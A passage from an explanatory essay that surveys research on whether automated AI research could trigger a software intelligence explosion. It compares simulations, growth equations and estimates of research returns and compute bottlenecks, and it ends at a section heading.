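In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate a company that has just built an AI able to do all its research. The AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so the supply of research labour rises 900-fold. Hardware stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The outcome depends mainly on three numbers:

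- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the AI starts work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The feedback strength, F, determines whether progress then accelerates or slows down. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that F starts above 1.
- The distance to the ceiling is how much more efficient software can become. They put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress.

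A 900-fold rise in labour speeds up software progress only about eightfold because the company can't run more experiments and its AI researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In the authors' economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times as fast, for a total of about 15. The authors chose a lower median estimate partly because less capable AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

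With the middle value of each number, the ceiling is 11 years' worth of progress away. The loop accelerates for only the first 1.8 years' worth, because F falls steadily to zero on the way to the ceiling. In the paper's formula, the pace peaks at no more than about a third above its starting value and returns to that value after 3.4 years' worth of progress.

The initial jump matters much more. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from hardware. If software improves eight times as fast and hardware stops growing, AI as a whole improves four times as fast as before. The 3.4 years' worth of progress would then take less than ten months.

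They ran the simulation many times, each time drawing the numbers at random from their ranges. The table shows how often the surge compressed a given amount of progress, measured at the recent pace, into a short period.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Making ten years of AI progress in one year requires a ceiling on software more than ten orders of magnitude away, and returns that stay high until software is close to that ceiling. Making thirty years of progress in one year would require a ceiling thirty orders of magnitude away, or a new kind of AI whose progress did not depend on effective compute.

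In another version of the simulation, AI help arrives gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year rises to 32%. But this version also starts with a higher F and a more distant ceiling, to allow for the improvements still to be made before full automation, so the higher chance doesn't show that a gradual start makes the surge bigger.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

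Davidson and Houlden need a ceiling because, in the standard model, any F that stays above 1 eventually makes the software level infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential and stay finite even without a ceiling. His example is the equation

dA/dt = A · log A

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The table compares it with two other equations. In each case A starts at 2, and the time scale makes it reach 4 after one year.

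| Rate of change of A is proportional to | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| A · log A | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| A² | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |

In the middle row, the logarithm of A doubles every year, so A is squared every year. This soon overtakes any exponential, but each squaring takes a full year, so A is finite at every date. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite after two years.

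More generally, if A rises at a rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level upwards. This integral is finite for A² but infinite for A · log A. With A · log A, F falls towards 1 but always stays above it. Measuring F at any moment would therefore show a self-sustaining acceleration, even though A would not become infinite in a finite time.

Ord suggests that this equation could arise if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, A. Total progress is then proportional to A · log A. But duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily change the outcome. If the loop really ran continuously, as these equations assume, Ord would consider this case of little importance.

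### How long one turn of the loop takes

In a continuous equation, every improvement immediately helps to find the next one, but in practice a company has to finish an AI before that AI can help build its successor. Ord shows that if this generation time never falls below a month, A can't become infinite by any date. The loop would make at most 12 turns a year, and each turn would add a finite amount, however large.

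For A to become infinite, the generation times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

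For A to become infinite by a finite date, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that all the turns together take a finite time. If successive turns take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 turns to pass ten years. A then stays finite at every date, even if each turn multiplies it by an ever larger factor. If the total time is finite, A becomes infinite even if each turn adds only one unit to it.

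Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Improvements to pretraining take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Growth can still be very fast if there is a minimum generation time. Suppose each generation is twice as good as the last, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. With no minimum, A becomes infinite after four years. If no generation can take less than a month, A is 4,096 times its starting level after four years and then grows 4,096-fold every year. Growth speeds up while the generation time is falling and becomes exponential once that time reaches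 the minimum. Ord expects the exponential to flatten later, as A nears a ceiling.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, on its median assumptions, training each new AI from scratch would make acceleration take only about 20% longer. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining requires a sixth doubling, which the AI developer uses to halve the length of the training run, initially about three months.

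The delay is this small only if training runs have already become shorter as progress sped up. If AI takes over the research suddenly, the first run is still long and the delay is much bigger. The next table shows how many months software takes to become infinite in Forethought's spreadsheet model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
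|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also starts from a faster pace. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter first, or improvements that need no new training run turn out to be large. The model reaches infinity because the AI retrains continually, with no minimum time for each turn of the loop. With a minimum, Ord's argument applies, and growth is a fast exponential that never reaches infinity.

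Extra chips may not remove that minimum. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. He compares this to a robot factory, which could not double its productivity within ten minutes no matter how many engineers it added.

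Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit rises as the tools for dividing and combining work improve. If the limit keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard prediction holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

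AI researchers can share code, records and results without years of training, so Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could cause a large, one-time rise in the limit. Progress would surge, then level off as improvement slowed. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises.

Ord is more doubtful. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". His mathematics supports only the narrower conclusion that faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to head for infinity. An AI that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would fit either outcome. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would help to tell the two outcomes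 apart.

He also warns that a curve can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a company measures how many tasks its AI completes between failures. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, the measure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it becomes infinite when the errors stop. The AI would then be perfectly reliable at those tasks but might still be unable to do others.

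### Why an acceleration might fizzle

Davidson and Houlden assume that F falls steadily, while Cunningham and colleagues look at what could make it fall. They break the loop into three links that companies could measure. One is r, and the other two, which together make up φ, run from software to capability and from capability to research effort. To estimate F, they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. They take r to be roughly 1, so the loop can sustain its own acceleration only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

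Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, which puts F at roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average is probably lower still.

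However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The authors think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

If one did begin, it could be what they call a "growth spurt", which ends because AI speeds up only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI could improve only one of two training processes that use equal compute, it could at most halve the total compute. The spurt would continue only if AI started improving the other process as well.

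Fixed hardware could have a similar effect if AI researchers invented methods that needed larger training runs than their company had chips for. But past researchers may have found so many such methods because their supply of chips kept growing. Researchers with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs, and Cunningham and colleagues think such methods might still make a rapid acceleration possible.

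They also cite an experiment in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns to it diminished much more slowly. This is direct evidence that today's agents soon use up the easy improvements. But the agents' curve comes from a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents missed.

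Data could also run short. People now supply much of the best training material, by demonstrating expert work or building software for an AI to reproduce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that people can no longer supply such material once AI is better than the experts, and that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. This argument is most convincing for tasks where a computer can check the answers.

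Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The bottlenecks make it plausible that F would fall during a surge, but they don't show how far AI would advance before that happened.

### How far a surge could carry AI

A surge that levels off could still produce AI far more capable than people. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic, to the first version of ChatGPT. In the simulation, a similar amount of progress probably takes less than a year, starting from AI that already matches leading experts in AI research.

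Davidson and Houlden illustrate a bigger surge, of six years' worth of progress, with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That much progress is a millionfold rise in effective compute. Greenblatt thinks this might let a company run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that began with 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed would end with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between each of these AIs and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

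Whether a surge gets that far depends on the ceiling, which is the least certain number in the simulation. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while a person grows up, and they assume that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes about 10^28. AI training could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

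They add another four to ten because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. People see little data for the size of their brains, and much of it is irrelevant to AI research. Brain cells also have to communicate slowly across physical distances, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. The authors guess a range for each factor and multiply the guesses.

A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* asked why better learning algorithms should bring a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or three-million-fold one. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess, and that the item covered all improvements not listed elsewhere. He agreed that the range for the ceiling should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. On this count, the 18% chance of ten years' worth of progress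 in one year is probably too low.

He also defended the estimate. Ten orders of magnitude is a very large gain by the standards of past machine learning, so even if F starts above 1, it has a good chance of dropping below 1 along the way. The ceiling may then matter less than how early returns decline. In the simulation, returns fall evenly up to the ceiling, but the authors acknowledge that they could drop much sooner if later gains required huge experiments, or stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its limit.

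Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. In the simulation, that equals one year of progress at the old pace, which a company moving four times as fast would make in three months.

Ord adds that a surge might stop well short of the best possible software. Neural networks may be a poor design compared with one that nobody has found, or the first AI to run the loop may have weaknesses that its successors inherit. Two companies' surges could therefore end at different levels, even on the same hardware.

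Even if software reaches a ceiling, AI could keep improving through better chips and more of them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips could add about two with current technology, or about six if they approached the physical limit on energy use. Producing more chips could add about five more, using solar power collected on Earth. The software figure includes Davidson and Houlden's guess about how far the brain is from the best possible learner, so it doesn't independently support their own figure. The chip figures suggest that progress could continue after the software surge ended, at a pace set by how quickly factories and power plants could be built.

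## How fast AI research gets harder

All three views depend on r, the returns to research effort. In the textbook case of full automation, the threshold for r is 1. Nobody can yet observe r for AI researchers, because people still do much of the research. The usual approach is to estimate r for people and assume it would be the same for AI.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the idea-production equation makes r the ratio of the two:

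r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort

Tadepalli applies this to leading AI companies. He expresses each growth rate as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so 0.92 means that efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and 0.86 means that research staff rises 2.4-fold:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

On this estimate, each doubling of cumulative effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the loop needs to sustain itself. But the 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom of the range, effort must grow 4.7-fold for each doubling of efficiency, and at the top by only about a third. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, r came out above 1 in 56% of the draws. (His model also sets a second condition for an explosion, on how fast AI takes over new tasks.)

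The staff figure averages headcount growth at OpenAI and at AI laboratories in general, which are close. The efficiency figure averages four measurements that differ much more. The last column of the table shows what r would be using each measurement alone.

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | Weight | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
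| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on the size of the training run | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The compute needed to run a model gets the most weight because it determines how many AI researchers the same chips can support. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the prices of a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Raw prices are no substitute, because they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from developers spending more on training to make their models cheaper to run.

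The other three measurements start in 2012, but the staff figure covers the hiring boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If staff grew more slowly before the boom, dividing the older efficiency gains by the newer staff growth makes the estimate of r too low. Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatch and calls the data "individually weak".

### From chess to language models

The best data come from computer chess. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, whose work Epoch AI summarises, studied Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change and estimate how many rating points it adds. The researchers converted those points into computing time by working out how much longer the old version would have to run to play as well as the new one. They measured research effort by the number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of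 0.15, so it is probably below 1.

For other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so they started with a broad range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that rate and the number of people publishing in the field. Forethought reports central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. None of these estimates is certain enough to establish that r is above 1.

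In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. The next table compares their results, as Tadepalli reports them, with the others.

| Field | Estimate by | Measure of effort | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
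| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, adjusted for fixed hardware | Davidson and Houlden | Researchers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The last row is on a different scale, because Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is a value of F, based on an r of 2.4. The rows also share evidence, so five estimates near 1 are weaker support than five independent studies would be. For example, the 1.4 relies on Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months, which is also one of Tadepalli's four measurements.

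Still, software research has not become harder nearly as fast as research in the US economy as a whole. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, which means that research effort must rise almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity. Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. A sceptic who argues from r alone needs a value below 1 for software, which is possible. But no evidence from software supports values as low as those implied by Chollet's account of physics.

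Forethought's figure is higher because it includes improvements that these estimates leave out. The estimates mostly count savings in training compute, but models also improve through better prompting, better tools and further training for particular tasks, which multiply those savings. Forethought guesses that including these could double r, and that including new capabilities could double it again. Its best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4, which falls to between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for fixed hardware. Without the two guessed doublings, the main evidence for an r well above 1 is the language-model estimate.

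### What counts as research effort

Nobody records research effort directly, so researchers estimate it from the number of papers or staff, and either can mislead. Because r depends only on growth rates, leaving some people out distorts the estimate of r only if their number grows at a different rate from the number of people counted.

Counts of researchers can miss people outside a field or company whose ideas it uses. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network unchanged and were largely inspired by work in computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out those vision researchers, just as a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out university researchers. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have, so total effort has grown more slowly than the headcounts suggest, and the true r is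 higher. But they add that this may matter little, because outside ideas may be of little use to the leading companies until someone has shown that they work in very large training runs.

This estimate of r could be far off. Tadepalli notes that the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by about 23% a year. Dividing the same efficiency gain by that growth rate would give an r of 4.4 instead of 1.07. But to benefit from such a high r, an AI company would have to automate the whole sector's research, not just its own.

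Counting experiment compute as part of research effort lowers r, because compute has grown faster than staff. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute, and that spending on compute grows 3.7-fold a year. With compute given that weight, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model of research, taken from Ryan Greenblatt, which gives compute a weight of 0.45 and labour 0.55. Those weights would put r at 0.87. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether effort includes compute, even before considering what happens when compute stops growing.

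As with chips, headcounts leave out the technology's own contribution to research, which Tadepalli assumes was small during the years he studied. But even a small contribution would matter. If each 1% gain in efficiency had added 0.1% to research effort, an apparent r of 1.07 would correspond to a true r of 0.97. The quality of researchers may also have changed. If companies hired the best people first and then expanded quickly, effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than it looks.

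### How fast algorithms improve

The numerator, the rate of efficiency progress, is even less certain. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the draws where efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it is in the fastest fifth.

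Tadepalli's estimate of a 2.5-fold yearly gain is lower than several others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from December 2025, estimated a sixfold gain, which would give an r of 2.1 with the same staff growth. Anson Ho later gave a range of twofold to fiftyfold, which would put r anywhere from 0.8 to 4.5. The sixfold estimate and Ho's range both measure savings in training models, not in running them.

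*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives an even higher figure, sixtyfold a year, based on how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. A critic objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with less compute is easy and shows little about how fast the best methods are improving. This is a good objection when estimating r, since a research workforce would start from the best methods available.

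Statements from inside the companies suggest that algorithmic progress is fast. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

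That supports a high share for algorithms, but the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how fast training compute grows. Suppose algorithms account for three quarters of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If training compute doubles each year, algorithms contribute three doublings a year, or an eightfold gain. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, they contribute about 90-fold. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high. If those overestimates have grown over time, outsiders have attributed some software progress to hardware, and their values of r are too low. A constant overestimate would not affect growth rates.

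Whether AI research appears to have made progress can depend on the measure used. A common one is pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. An estimate of r based on loss would have missed that improvement. At OpenAI, loss has fallen faster since early 2026 without an equivalent acceleration in capabilities. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

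### Gains that came from data or from scale

Some of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the two effects separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipes and data and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

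If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. This yearly rate is far below the sixfold estimate, but the experiment used only public methods and data and small training runs of up to 10^19 operations. It also left out reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has occurred.

If better data accounts for a large share of the gains, the effect on r depends on who did the work. When researchers write better filters for web text, the gain comes from research and belongs in the calculation. When companies pay outside experts to write examples, the experts' work adds to the gain, but the experts are left out of the count of researchers. If their work has grown faster than research staff, the estimate of r is too high. Ho and Whitfill do not think a large role for data would rule out an explosion, because AI could do some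 of the data work by checking and filtering data or inventing more varied problems.

Growing training runs may inflate the estimates too, because some methods, like the Transformer, help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical company. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But with hardware fixed, the company could not have trained the larger model. It should test the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, where the old ones might need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match them, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

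Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. But in his example, which uses invented numbers, the correction from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate, and so r, by about a quarter. A correction of that size would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. The real correction could be smaller or larger.

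Over longer periods, most of the measured gain in efficiency can depend on scale. One of Tadepalli's four measurements comes from researchers who retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gives the yearly gain of 1.1-fold and the r of 0.10. That r is too pessimistic for a loop on fixed hardware, because existing chips are already enough for large training runs, and methods that work well at that scale would remain useful. It would be a fair guide only if nearly all the benefit of new methods came from runs bigger than the company could run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such methods as only weak evidence against projecting past progress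 forward, and says they could count for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

### Whether past returns will last

Even a perfect measurement of r would describe only past research. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The equation uses β to account for gains becoming harder to find, but it treats β as constant, whereas r must fall as software nears its limit.

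The simple division also assumes that efficiency has grown at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether capabilities have grown steadily by fitting different curves to past results and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

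If efficiency has accelerated as well, dividing the average growth rates gives too low a value. In the idea-production equation, the correct formula is then:

r = (growth rate of efficiency + a/β) / growth rate of effort

where a is the rate at which efficiency growth is itself rising. With β at 0.5 and efficiency growth rising by 10% a year, the estimate of 1.07 becomes about 1.3. But the acceleration could have another cause. If AI has been adding to research effort, effort has grown faster than headcount, and the formula needs a larger number on the bottom. A one-time jump from the invention of reasoning models would be a third explanation, and would say little about the trend. The same data could therefore justify raising r, lowering it or leaving it alone.

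Ho and Whitfill have a more basic doubt about whether the equation applies to a software intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for whole economies, where productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the research workforce could grow by several factors of ten within a few years. Nobody has tested the equation under such conditions, and it lacks the limit on parallel work that Trammell adds. Ho and Whitfill also think a λ above 1, as in GovAI's calculation, is unrealistic, but they hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone.

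Epoch AI observes that software and hardware have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which is also consistent with Forethought's worry that hardware would stop making new ideas possible if it stayed fixed.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistics on the same historical data will not settle much, and propose experiments instead:

- Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from data by changing the data and the algorithms separately. Patel and Han have since done this on a small scale.
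- A company could give its researchers different compute budgets at random, then compare how many useful improvements each group finds. If the groups with little compute did almost as well, experiment compute would deserve less weight in the measure of effort.
- Researchers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a company with fixed hardware could find improvements cheaply, and past estimates of r would be a better guide.

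These experiments would correct the inputs to r but not measure r itself. A randomised trial lasting a few months shows how much more a team achieves with more compute, but not how much harder improvements become once the team has found the easy ones. Measuring this requires a record of effort and efficiency over several years, with efficiency always measured at the same scale of training. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures for such a comparison. Only they can produce them for the leading models, because testing a method at that scale takes as much compute as a leading training run, and few outside the companies have that much.

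## Whether more thinking helps when experiments and people are scarce

The feedback strength depends on φ, the returns to intelligence, as much as on r. Better software lets a company run more AI workers, and more capable ones, on the same chips. It doesn't provide more people for the work that AI can't do, and it may not provide more experiments. If research needs thinking, people and experiments in fixed proportions, extra thinking alone achieves nothing, and the loop is damped even if r is high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson counts the shortage of compute for experiments among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

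### Trading thinking for experiments

Suppose a company's research has two inputs, thinking and experiments, which matter equally at first. AI multiplies the thinking by 100, while the number of experiments stays the same. If researchers can work out on paper which designs will fail, they can test only the most promising ones, and the extra thinking makes up for most of the shortage of experiments. But if every idea needs a trial run before anyone can use it, the extra ideas only lengthen the queue for experiments.

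Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. If σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions and ignores the price. If σ is above 1, it responds so strongly that it spends a larger share of its budget on whatever has become cheaper. With T for thinking and X for experiments, both starting at 1, the standard formula for research effort is:

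E = (½ · T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of T · X. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when only thinking increases. The last column gives the value φ approaches if thinking rises in proportion to the software level, A.

| Substitution | σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times | φ in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
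| Easy | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | 1 |
| Middle case | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Difficult | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With easy substitution, experiments matter less and less, and the loop runs away if r is above 1. With any σ below 1, effort has a ceiling and φ falls to zero. The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 but 16 when σ is 0.8, which would allow a large surge before the loop weakened. The ceiling also depends on which input is scarcer at the start. If σ is 0.5 and experiments have a weight of only a tenth, it is 10.

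In the middle case, φ equals thinking's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill estimate at one third. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they calculate that this divides the effective returns by about three, bringing them below 1. Their growth figures imply an r of 0.96 and so an F of about 0.3. Feedback would then make progress about 1.5 times as fast, as long as staff and chips kept growing. The loop would sustain itself only if r were above 3.

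This treats a 1% improvement in software as equivalent to 1% more AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that imply a 1% gain in training efficiency is worth 1% to 2% more workers, because the workers also get smarter. φ would then be between one third and two thirds, and an r between 1.5 and 3 would be enough. But those estimates combine two studies of different tasks, and the figures are out of date.

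### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

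They got opposite answers depending on what they counted as an input. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58, which means the inputs substitute easily for each other. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are needed in fixed proportions.

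The same spending can support both answers because the largest training runs grew so fast. Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest training run becomes ten times as big. Wages stay the same, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. Per unit, compute has become cheaper and the company has shifted spending towards it, as it would if compute could easily replace staff. But an experiment the size of the largest run now costs five times as much. If careful thinking could replace such experiments, the company would have cut back on them and spent a larger share on staff. It spent a larger share on compute instead, so it probably needed those experiments.

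If σ is 2.58, φ approaches 1 once AI can do all the thinking, and an explosion only requires r to be above 1. If σ is zero, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

They also repeated the estimates with different data. The frontier-size version's results were always close to zero or negative, but the other version's results were less stable.

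| Data | σ, counting all research compute | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

When compute prices are calculated with the different method, σ falls below 1, the threshold between a feedback loop that can run away and one that reaches a ceiling. So even the more favourable version is not reliable evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

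The frontier-size version also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always one third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include operations and product staff, and they filled gaps in the pay data from sources such as job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

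The analysis also treats all labour as equally skilled. It therefore compares adding researchers with adding compute, and cannot show what smarter researchers would achieve with the same compute.

### When people are scarce

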